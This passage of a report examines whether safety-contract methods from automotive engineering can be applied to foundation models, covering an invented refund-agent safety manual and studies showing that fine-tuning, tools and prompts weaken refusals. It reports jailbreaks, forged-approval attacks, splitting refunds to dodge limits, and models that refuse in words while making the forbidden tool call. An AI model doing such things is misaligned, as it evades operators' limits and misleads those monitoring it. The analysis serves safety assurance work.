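The method needs a lot of data. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, and most would have few observations or none. The method also treats every failure to detect a person as equally serious, whether the person is close and fully visible or far away and half hidden. It can't account for a situation that nobody listed. Herd and colleagues tested only single components and left combining several contracts for future work.

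### What a contract leaves out

These calculations all start from a list of assumptions and a requirement. The main objection to safety contracts is that a supplier cannot get the assumptions or the requirement right without a system to examine, because safety is a property of systems.

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, use the example of software that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The software cannot hurt anyone by itself, but a wrong estimate can lead the driver to run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power. The developer of a general-purpose fuel estimator might never learn of that danger. Graydon and Bate therefore describe contracts written out of context as guesses about what future systems might require. They also warn that engineers who study components separately may overlook interactions,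 such as those between speed control and stability control on a slippery road.

A supplier could try to replace guesswork with an analysis of every likely use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles. A car might have a motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. The arrangement can change the hazard, since unwanted force from a motor at one wheel could pull the car to one side. Allowing for these different arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. The paper gives no figures for the extra effort, but a motor has a narrow purpose and only a few possible positions, so a more versatile product is likely to be harder to analyse. The paper also describes the analysis of an SEooC as similar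 in concept to developers' evaluations of general-purpose AI models.

Even if a supplier predicts every use, it may not know everything its product depends on. Graydon and Bate point out that no formal analysis can prove that a list of assumptions is complete, because nobody can prove that a model doesn't oversimplify the world. Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan challenged people in an informal contest to list the conditions under which a simple simulation of a falling body is valid, and no participant found more than 75% of the conditions eventually identified.

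The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed because its software relied on a hidden assumption that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its movement and orientation, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), one part of the software aligned the system before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which Ariane 5 did not need. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value could not reach that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off.

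The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to extreme positions, and the rocket broke up. A second unit protects well against random hardware faults, but here both units failed because their software relied on the same false assumption.

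The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, believing that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning did not appear in the code, and the Board found that the assumption was effectively hidden from outside reviewers. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on the new flight path. They left the real unit out of the full flight simulations as well, partly because they considered it fully qualified on its own.

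The unit was not an SEooC, since its developers had built it for a known rocket. The accident is also a warning about relying on a good service record. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers state all restrictions on the use of equipment, search the software for implicit assumptions and include trajectory data in specifications. It did not reject reuse, and these recommendations support explicit contracts. But the Board also called for tests of the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. A realistic test could have exposed the failure without anyone suspecting it, whereas a written restriction would have helped only if someone had recognised the velocity limit as an assumption.

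Unclear assumptions also make it hard to decide who should have noticed a problem. *Safety Element out of Context*, co-written by engineers from Audi and Infineon, attributes this to the way requirements pass along the supply chain. Requirements based on assumptions are ambiguous, and the companies find it difficult to allocate responsibility. The paper uses generic software for controlling electric motors to try out improvements. *A Preliminary Study towards a Quantitative Approach for Compositional Safety Assurance* (2012) proposes that integrators measure the gap between assumed and actual conditions instead of relying on inspections. Measuring the gap would make known assumptions less ambiguous but would not reveal missing ones.

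### The case for modular assurance

Supporters of modular assurance accept that somebody must analyse the whole system, but argue that this is more manageable if the analysis has clear parts. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) report that a safety argument for a complex system can easily become too cluttered to develop and maintain. They draw on their experience at DNV, a company that assesses ships and industrial systems.

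The proposed method uses one module of argument for each component and one for each link between components. A component's module shows that its guarantee follows from its assumptions. A link's module shows that what one part provides is enough for what another part assumes. In the example, a system with three components has four modules for the system and its components and four for the links. If engineers replace a component and its guarantee changes, they have to assure the new component and re-examine the link, but the system's module stays the same. In an earlier version of the method, which did not separate arguments about components from arguments about links, they would have had to re-examine the system's entire argument. Specialists can also write the module for their own component without learning contract theory.

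The division suits what each company knows. Hodge and colleagues observe that the supplier of a sensor knows its properties best but can say little about the safety of a whole factory. They studied a commercial radio system that tracks driverless vehicles and stops them before they enter a danger zone. Its reported accuracy was 30 cm for 98% of positions, so the researchers placed the stopping line 30 cm outside the zone. The supplier could not have told them how the vehicle's speed, the timing of the radio signals and the control software affected the vehicle's ability to stop in time, so they ran experiments to find out.

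Graydon and Bate also see a use for contracts, despite their criticism. They would let developers reuse a component's safety argument if an assumed requirement covers the real one, the documented assumptions hold, and analysts find nothing else in the new system that undermines the evidence. The formula M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G ⊆ R covers the first two conditions, but it has no term for the analysts' search for things the contract omits, and no checklist can show that such a search is complete.

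Graydon and Bate would also separate evidence that stays valid from evidence that the integrator must produce again. A review showing that a test plan covers every requirement remains useful when developers compile the software for a different chip, but the integrator must rerun the tests because the new compiler or its settings may introduce errors. They suggest that suppliers deliver the reusable evidence as a finished argument, along with a template with marked gaps for the integrator's own results. They regard a supplier's figures for execution time and memory use as a guide to choosing a component, and expect the integrator to measure both again in the finished system.

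## What would a safety manual for a foundation model contain?

No standard prescribes a safety manual for a foundation model, but engineers have already applied parts of the SEooC scheme to AI, and their work suggests what such a manual would need.

### Existing work on AI elements

The German electrical engineering association VDE publishes VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a cross-industry family of rules for systems that pursue a goal on their own and adapt to the situation. The first part, *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (VDE, 2021), sets out a lifecycle modelled on IEC 61508, the standard that ISO 26262 adapted for cars. According to the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, the rules include a concept called "trustworthiness out of context", based on ISO 26262. Trustworthiness here covers safety, security, usability and other qualities.

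The concept is for generic products such as cobots, robots that work alongside people and that users can easily reprogram for a new job. A cobot's maker can prove some of its properties before anyone has chosen the job. But the Johner Institute says the maker must define an intended purpose for each use, however easy the reprogramming is. A cobot maker might do this for a dozen jobs, but the provider of a foundation model could not do it for every task. Part 5 of VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* covers development at the technology level, and its current version dates from July 2025.

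ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), counts a trained model as an AI element. It has clauses on deriving safety requirements for AI elements, defining their possible inputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. It covers a vehicle's interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle, but not the development of those elements, so developing a model that runs in a provider's data centre and answers requests from a car would be out of scope. ISO does allow developers to use the document as a reference for such elements if their own field has no guidance.

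*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the University of York, divides a safety case into modules and gives general-purpose models their own place in it. One module contains the argument that using the system is ethically acceptable. That argument depends on a second module, which covers the safety of the whole system, and the second depends on arguments about the models inside the system. For a single-purpose model, such as one that recognises pedestrians, developers argue that it meets the requirements the system places on it in a defined environment. For a general-purpose model, they take each dangerous capability, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and argue either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

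A shop could not use an argument about a model's dangerous capabilities to work out how often the model grants refunds it should refuse. Habli and colleagues allow an optional link between the two kinds of model argument, because developers often build single-purpose tools on general-purpose models. A safety manual could supply the claims needed for this link, although their scheme does not include one.

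No provider appears to offer a foundation model as an SEooC. A provider could describe a model as an SEooC in documents that only its customers see, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates the integrator's position with an invented safety case. In it, a company called RobotCorp uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp argues that its own configured agent, including the scaffold and permissions, is safe. It lists the model as supplied, along with the internet and the legal environment, among the things the case relies on but does not assure. A car company that relies on a supplier's chip in the same way could consult the chip's safety manual.

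### Four sample entries

An online shop might want an agent to answer customers' messages, look up their orders and issue refunds. The provider of the underlying model might offer a safety manual for this kind of use. The four entries below from such a manual are invented, including all the figures.

| Type of entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Assumed requirement | The agent shall not issue a refund that the shop's written policy forbids. |
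| Guarantee | When a customer asks in English for a forbidden refund, the model calls the refund tool in at most 0.1% of conversations. In tests it did so in 6 of 12,000. The figure excludes attempts to deceive the model. |
| Assumption of use | The developer's instructions contain the shop's whole refund policy, and the model receives the purchase date, the price and any earlier refunds from the shop's own records. |
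| Known failure | When a customer pastes in a forged approval from a manager, the model calls the refund tool in 3% of conversations (45 of 1,500 tests). The tool must reject refunds totalling more than €100 per order unless an employee has approved them. |

The guarantee covers only the model, not the whole agent to which the requirement applies, and a rate of 0.1% does not satisfy a "shall not" requirement. The shop must therefore either judge the rate tolerable or add its own check. Ordinary software can compare the purchase date with a 30-day limit before any money moves. It cannot easily judge whether a customer's photograph shows a damaged parcel, so the shop would still depend on the model's rate for that part of the policy.

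### Requirements and guarantees

To write the first entry, the provider has to predict what integrators will need. A provider that hosts its own model may be better placed to do this than a chip maker, because it can study how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which scored 13 providers on what they disclose, credits Anthropic with publishing findings from a million consumer conversations. But IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack information from their customers about how much the models are used and for what purposes. Providers like these would have to ask likely integrators, as Renesas did with carmakers.

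The provider could state the refund requirement as a measured limit. It could not just use an ASIL, because that scale rates the risk of injury on the road and a wrong refund only costs money. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. The alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, identify 95% of active fires in the images of the area, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The shop could likewise base its limit on the error rate of its present staff.

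A rate is most useful when it measures a single hazard and comes with a baseline. Another York example is a model that recommends doses of a drug for patients with sepsis, for whom a sudden large change of dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the training to penalise sudden changes, the rate fell to 8%. A single score for the quality of the recommendations could have hidden the problem.

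The provider must also show that its tests support the rate. In the sample entry, 6 failures in 12,000 tests is 0.05%, but the true rate could be higher. If the tests are independent of each other and resemble the shop's conversations, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

11.84 / 12,000 ≈ 0.099%

where 11.84 is the largest average number of failures that would still produce six or fewer 5% of the time. The claim of 0.1% therefore just holds. With no failures in n tests, the upper limit is about 3/n. A provider that never saw the model fail would still need about 3,000 tests to claim 0.1%, and about 300,000 to claim 0.001%.

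According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), chip designers who supply an SEooC should verify it exhaustively for every configuration of its parameters, or argue why they have not. A foundation model's configuration includes its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far, so nobody could test every combination. The provider would instead have to argue that its test conversations resemble real ones.

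This limits how broad a guarantee can be. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that present evidence does not justify general claims about how safe or ethical a model is, because they would require information about a very large number of situations, and a few serious lapses could change the verdict. The sample guarantee covers only one decision, in one language, under a written policy.

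*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes a stricter view, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Like Graydon and Bate, it holds that safety depends on the system around the software. A manual could allow for this by claiming only a rate under stated conditions and leaving the integrator to judge safety. But the paper also concludes that in many safety-critical settings, building a simpler system may be more logical than using general-purpose AI. A manual cannot resolve that objection, because it concerns whether the integrator should choose such a model at all.

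Evaluators already limit their results to a stated use. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) covered one use, an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It warned that a good result does not automatically extend to other uses, such as customer service. But it observed that there are almost no uses in which a model should justify violence, and Habli and colleagues hold that some behaviours, such as undermining human oversight, are a concern in any context. A manual could therefore have a short general part on behaviour that matters almost everywhere, followed by a separate profile for each use the provider has tested.

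### Assumptions of use

The sample assumption concerns instructions and data. If the shop's policy mentions a 30-day limit but the instructions leave it out, the model cannot apply the limit, and the provider's test results are no longer valid for that use. The assumption is specific enough to check, in principle, by comparing the policy with the instructions. "The developer gives clear instructions" would be too vague, like Microchip's "proper" bypass caps.

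Permissions need their own entries because they support different claims from those about the model's accuracy. The limit of €100 per order supports the claim that no single order can cost the shop more than €100 without an employee's approval. The refund tool has to enforce this limit, because a limit that appears only in the instructions may not hold when the model makes a mistake. A watchdog has to be outside the processor it watches for a similar reason. Habli and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for drones, in which a monitor stops an AI component from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to the propellers. They note that such a monitor may reduce what developers have to prove about the model.

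The sample entry relies on human approval for larger refunds. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds an hour from the model's summaries would satisfy the wording but catch few errors. The manual would have to state what employees see, such as the order record and the customer's messages, and how much time they have for each decision. It should also require that employees can refuse a refund without repercussions. Habli and colleagues point out that human oversight suffers in organisations where people do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

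The provider can state the monitoring condition in numbers. Suppose the manual requires the shop to review 1,000 conversations a month in which customers asked for forbidden refunds without trying to deceive the agent, and to suspend the refund tool if it finds four or more wrong calls. If the error rate is at the guaranteed maximum of 0.1%, the shop would expect one wrong call in the sample and would suspend the tool by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 1%, the shop would suspend the tool in about 99% of months, but if the rate only doubles, it would do so in about 14%. The provider could therefore assume that the shop will notice a large deterioration quickly, but not a small one.

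The reviewers also have to work out the right answer for each conversation themselves. Habli and colleagues mention the same difficulty with image classifiers, whose performance is hard to measure in operation because the system has no correct answer to compare its output with.

The manual would also list excluded uses. The sample guarantee does not cover conversations in French, refunds as gift cards, or an agent that can also change delivery addresses. An exclusion of this kind means the provider has no evidence for that use, and the shop may go ahead if it produces its own evidence.

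The manual needs a rule for fine-tuning, which is further training on the integrator's own data, because it changes the model that the provider tested. The simplest rule is that the guarantee lapses until someone repeats the tests. Adding retrieval, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model, changes the model's input but not the model. Habli and colleagues suggest that developers could justify retrieval in the safety argument for the specific purpose. For the refund agent, the shop would have to provide that justification.

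### Evidence and known failures

For each guarantee, the integrator would need to know exactly which version of the model the provider tested, what instructions and tools the tests used, and how the provider judged the answers. The description of the version should include any quantization, which is a reduction in numerical precision that lets a model run with less memory and computation, because a provider may offer the same model in more than one form.

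The evidence should also show how far the tests overlap with the training data. A model may do well on a question because the answer was in its training data. Wan and colleagues report that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap. Twelve published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them, and only IBM did so for its risk evaluations.

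Average results can hide the conditions that matter. Habli and colleagues describe tests of several image classifiers on pictures with increasing haze. The classifiers lost accuracy at different rates, and the best one on clear pictures was not the best in thick haze. An integrator choosing between two models to handle refunds could face a similar problem if one is more accurate with honest customers and the other is harder to fool.

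The sample manual treats forged approvals as a known failure. The provider might have preferred to assume that customers never forge them, which would have made the guarantee look complete, but the shop could never rely on such a guarantee because it cannot make its customers honest. The wheel loader's contract on out-of-range inputs had a similar flaw.

A separate rate lets the shop estimate its losses. Suppose customers ask for forbidden refunds in 20,000 conversations a month, and 1% of these involve a forged approval. The two rates then give

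19,800 × 0.001 + 200 × 0.03 ≈ 26

wrong calls to the refund tool a month. If word of the trick spreads and the share of forgeries rises to 10%, the total becomes

18,000 × 0.001 + 2,000 × 0.03 = 78

although the model has not changed. If each call concerns a different order and no employee approves a forbidden refund, the limit keeps the loss below €7,800. A chip maker does not have this problem with random hardware faults, which do not become more common because someone has read about them.

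Outside testers can also provide evidence of failures. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The American results, which Habli and colleagues reproduce, showed that jailbreaks (inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards) could lead it to assist with harmful requests. An integrator could treat such a result as a warning, but couldn't calculate anything without the failure rate for its own kind of use.

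### What providers publish

Wan and colleagues' index is the broadest measure of what integrators can find out from public documents. It covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so it predates the models on sale in late 2026. The companies scored an average of 17.8 out of 36 on downstream matters, which concern how people use the model and what happens after release. The lowest score was 7 and the highest, IBM's, was 33. The main topics varied widely:

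| Downstream topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse and other risks in applications | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Policy on the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Impact | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |

Companies therefore publish far more about what customers should do than about what they actually do. The average total score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also changed the indicators and made several stricter. A point shows only that a company disclosed something. None of the 36 downstream indicators covers whether the company guarantees a result under stated conditions. The index would also miss anything a provider gives its customers privately, as STMicroelectronics does with its FMEDA reports.

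A system card is a report, usually including test results, that a provider publishes with a new model. It mainly describes the model. A test result in it could become evidence for a guarantee, but only if the provider also stated the conditions under which an integrator can expect the same result. Even then, the result might not hold after the integrator's changes. According to Wan and colleagues, only 4 of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Eight listed the risk-reduction measures they had trained into the model, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well the measures worked. Without a success rate, an integrator cannot include a safeguard in safety calculations.

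Developer documentation comes closest to assumptions of use, because it is written for the people who build applications. The index scores providers on whether they offer or recommend measures against attacks and whether they publish guidance on responsible use. Companies scored higher on measures in applications than on any other topic in the index, with seven receiving full marks and DeepSeek receiving zero. An integrator could test whether it has followed specific advice, such as keeping customers' text separate from the developer's instructions. For that advice to serve as an assumption of use, the provider would also have to state what the model achieves when integrators follow it.

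OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and was reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

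This order of authority helps the shop, whose customers are the users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can explicitly override some of the principles, and that OpenAI has moved the one on controlling side effects into this group. The shop should therefore not rely on such a principle to restrain a customer who wants a refund, and should instead put its own limits in the developer's instructions, which take priority over the customer's. A safety manual could list this as an assumption of use, and the shop could test the limits by playing a customer who tells the agent to ignore them.

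Mowshowitz also reports a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the refund tool had a limit of €100 for each refund instead of each order, an agent could pay back €150 by issuing two refunds of €75. The shop could test for that too, but the note does not specify how often the model complies. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in difficult cases. An integrator writing tests would need examples of difficult cases most.

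The Spec states intentions that the models may not meet. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI's earlier post *our approach to the model spec* explains that the Spec also contains commitments about how OpenAI intends to train and deploy its models. An integrator cannot test the commitments about training by observing the model.

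On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that overall compliance with an earlier version of the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because these rates were measured, they come closer to a guarantee than the Spec itself does. But the tests cover every aspect of behaviour, including personality and tone, so the shop could not tell whether the 13% non-compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking consists of clumsy phrasing or of actions that a developer had forbidden. OpenAI would have to give the test conditions and a separate rate for each behaviour before an integrator could use the figures in a safety argument.

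### Why a usage policy is not an assumption of use

Every company in the index published an acceptable use policy setting out permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. Such a policy can resemble a list of assumptions of use, since both restrict what the integrator may do with the product. But an integrator that obeys the policy gains only permission to keep using the model, while the shop can rely on the rate of 0.1% if it meets the assumptions of use in the sample manual.

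In safety contract notation, a usage policy provides something like A, the set of permitted uses, but doesn't limit what the model does within them. The guarantee G then contains every possible run, so any model satisfies the contract, however unreliable it is. The shop could follow the whole policy and still lose money on wrong refunds.

Breaking a usage policy also has different consequences from not meeting an assumption of use. A provider may suspend a customer who breaks its policy, whereas an integrator that does not meet an assumption may still go ahead, as with the microcontrollers, if it can show that another measure works as well. That option makes sense only when the rule exists to support a technical claim. No additional safeguard can make up for breaking a policy against using a model to write fraudulent reviews, because writing them is the harm the policy is meant to prevent.

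Some policy rules could also serve as assumptions of use. The index includes a question about which uses a policy permits only under certain conditions, and an integrator may be able to test such a condition. Suppose a policy lets agents make payments only if an employee approves the large ones. To turn this rule into an assumption of use, the provider would have to define "large", describe what the employee must see, and publish the rate of wrong payments it measured with that approval in place.

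## Do a model's tested safety properties survive integration?

A guarantee in a safety manual describes the model as the provider tested it. Soldering a microcontroller to a board does not change its circuits, so the component M in the formula M ∩ A ⊆ G is the same in the car as in the supplier's laboratory. But the integrator of a foundation model may retrain it, give it new standing instructions, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Retraining changes M. The other changes don't affect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but they may put the model in conditions the provider never tested.

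Most experiments on such changes measure refusal, meaning whether a model declines a harmful request. The online shop is more concerned about wrong refunds, but providers train their models to refuse, so refusal should be among the behaviours most likely to survive integration.

### Fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and replies.

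Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the same collections. They trained each combination of model and collection five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, training runs that differed only in their seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, so a test of one fine-tuned model does not cover another trained the same way.

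The researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and the results were far less harmful. New content therefore seems to do more damage than retraining itself. This is a problem for integrators, who fine-tune a model to give it something new. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, so later training could easily disturb it.

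Newer results are mixed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning four small models on five harmless datasets and testing them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common later. By the last pass, the two largest models were about as safe as before, a smaller one was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. These results may differ from those of the 2025 study partly because the two studies measured safety differently. The 2025 study counted fulfilled requests, whereas the 2026 study mainly counted answers that an automated judge rated harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to the same models, the results did not agree.

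The judge could also be wrong. Some of the models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they answered unsafe questions the same way. The judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies widely between medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.6 for unsafe behaviour, one medical version scored 4.8, and another, UltraMedical, scored 61.2. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found consistent safety improvements in UltraMedical and worse results in three other medical models. The two benchmarks set different tasks and may not have used the same version of UltraMedical. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that the average success rate of attacks across five model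 families and four ordinary tasks rose from 32% to 40% after fine-tuning. A hospital could not tell from that average whether it had chosen a model like the one that scored 4.8 or the one that scored 61.2.

These results support the sample manual's rule that a guarantee lapses after fine-tuning. However, an integrator may not realise that the rule applies when someone else did the fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that public collections offer fine-tuned models, which organisations may reuse without repeating the original safety training. An integrator that downloads one of these models cannot rely on the original provider's figures.

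### From answering to acting

Tools can weaken a model's refusals even without retraining. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in several settings on the same harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with software functions for carrying it out. The table shows the share of tasks that each model refused when it could only chat, when it could see the tools but had to reply in words, and when the prompt told it to use them.

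| Model | Chat only | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

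All eight models refused less often with tools than in chat, and part of the drop came as soon as the tools were visible. An agent-style prompt without tools made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost the same share of tasks in chat, but with tools one refused about 10% and the other 78%. A provider therefore cannot give integrators a chat refusal rate and a standard amount to subtract for tool use.

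The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless tasks when tools were present. But at the same strength of that signal, a model was less likely to refuse with tools than without. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and had to score chat replies and tool calls by different methods, so the exact drops in refusal may not apply to a leading model that reasons before it acts.

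Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced much of the problem to the format of tool descriptions, which developers usually write in a structured form that programs can read. On their own set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% in chat and 3% as an agent. They also measured how well an internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The signal scored 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with the full agent prompt. When they rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text, the score rose to 0.885. When they kept the structured format but replaced the words with nonsense, it rose only to 0.776.

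A developer could easily consider this format irrelevant to safety and so might leave it out of a list of assumptions, much like the velocity limit in Ariane 5's software. Pan and colleagues added a separate check that judges each request using plain-text descriptions before the agent can act. Across four models, average refusal of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, but nearly three in ten were still not refused.

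An integrator may also want to know how many of the refusals in a provider's chat tests it can expect to lose. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, calculated this for five models:

share lost = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, about 150 of those 289 (52%) led to an unsafe call. Command R 7B had the lowest such share, 10%, partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

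A model can refuse a request in its written reply while carrying it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that said it had to follow data protection rules while it queried and exported the forbidden data. The paper reports such cases in all six of the leading models tested. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. An integrator who monitored only the written replies would count all of these as successful refusals.

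*Before Retrieval Begins* also gives evidence that refusal can carry over from text to tool use. Training on written refusals alone reduced harmful tool use by about 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three models, without worsening the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same training damaged ordinary tool use in several other models, so the provider would have to measure the effect for each model.

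### Instructions and retrieved documents

Integrators nearly always write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with one that added safety reminders and one that encouraged tool use. For Gemma 3 27B, the safety reminders cut the share of lost refusals from 25% to 3%. For Mistral 7B, they only cut it from 25% to 23%, and encouraging tool use raised it to 49%. Qwen3-14B still lost 39% with the reminders.

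Cartagena and Teixeira found similar differences in larger models. Changing the prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. Most of their scenarios used jailbreak techniques, so the figures reflect behaviour under attack more than in ordinary use. They also counted 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway, even though the prompt contained safety instructions.

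Because of this sensitivity, a provider could publish the exact safety wording it used in its tests and make including that wording an assumption of use. It would be easy to check whether an integrator had included the text. However, the integrator could still undo the effect by adding a sentence of its own. Cartagena and Teixeira's tool-encouraging prompt told the model to use all available tools to give the most complete answer possible, and a shop might well write such an instruction to improve its service. The manual would need to restrict such additions or require new tests after them.

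There is less evidence about retrieved documents. Pan and colleagues lengthened a chat prompt with harmless text until it was about as long as the full agent prompt. For Llama, their measure of the refusal signal fell only from 0.927 to 0.916, and the other two models also kept most of the signal. Extra length alone therefore seems to matter little. But the added text described the assistant's role, whereas a retrieved document would usually concern the user's request. A returns handbook with many examples of exceptions might make a refund agent more generous, so the shop would have to test the agent with the handbook in place. Documents written by an attacker are a separate problem.

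### Scaffolds and teams

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety results can survive in a scaffold. Gringras put six leading models of February 2026 through 60,112 scored tests of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), comparing direct questions with three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds, one in which the model alternates between reasoning and action and one in which several agents work together, each changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point.

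The third scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers. It splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate worker and combines the results. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the workers received a different question from the one in the benchmark. Even without a scaffold, changing the same items from multiple-choice to open-ended questions altered the scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

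These results do not contradict the studies of tool use, because Gringras did not test whether a model would carry out a harmful request. A model can answer questions about as truthfully in a scaffold as outside it and still refuse far fewer harmful requests when it gets access to payment software. The averages also hide large differences. On sycophancy, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers must test each configuration.

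Teams of agents raise a further problem, because agents that each do their own job can produce a worse result together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, which gives a minimum average of

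(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

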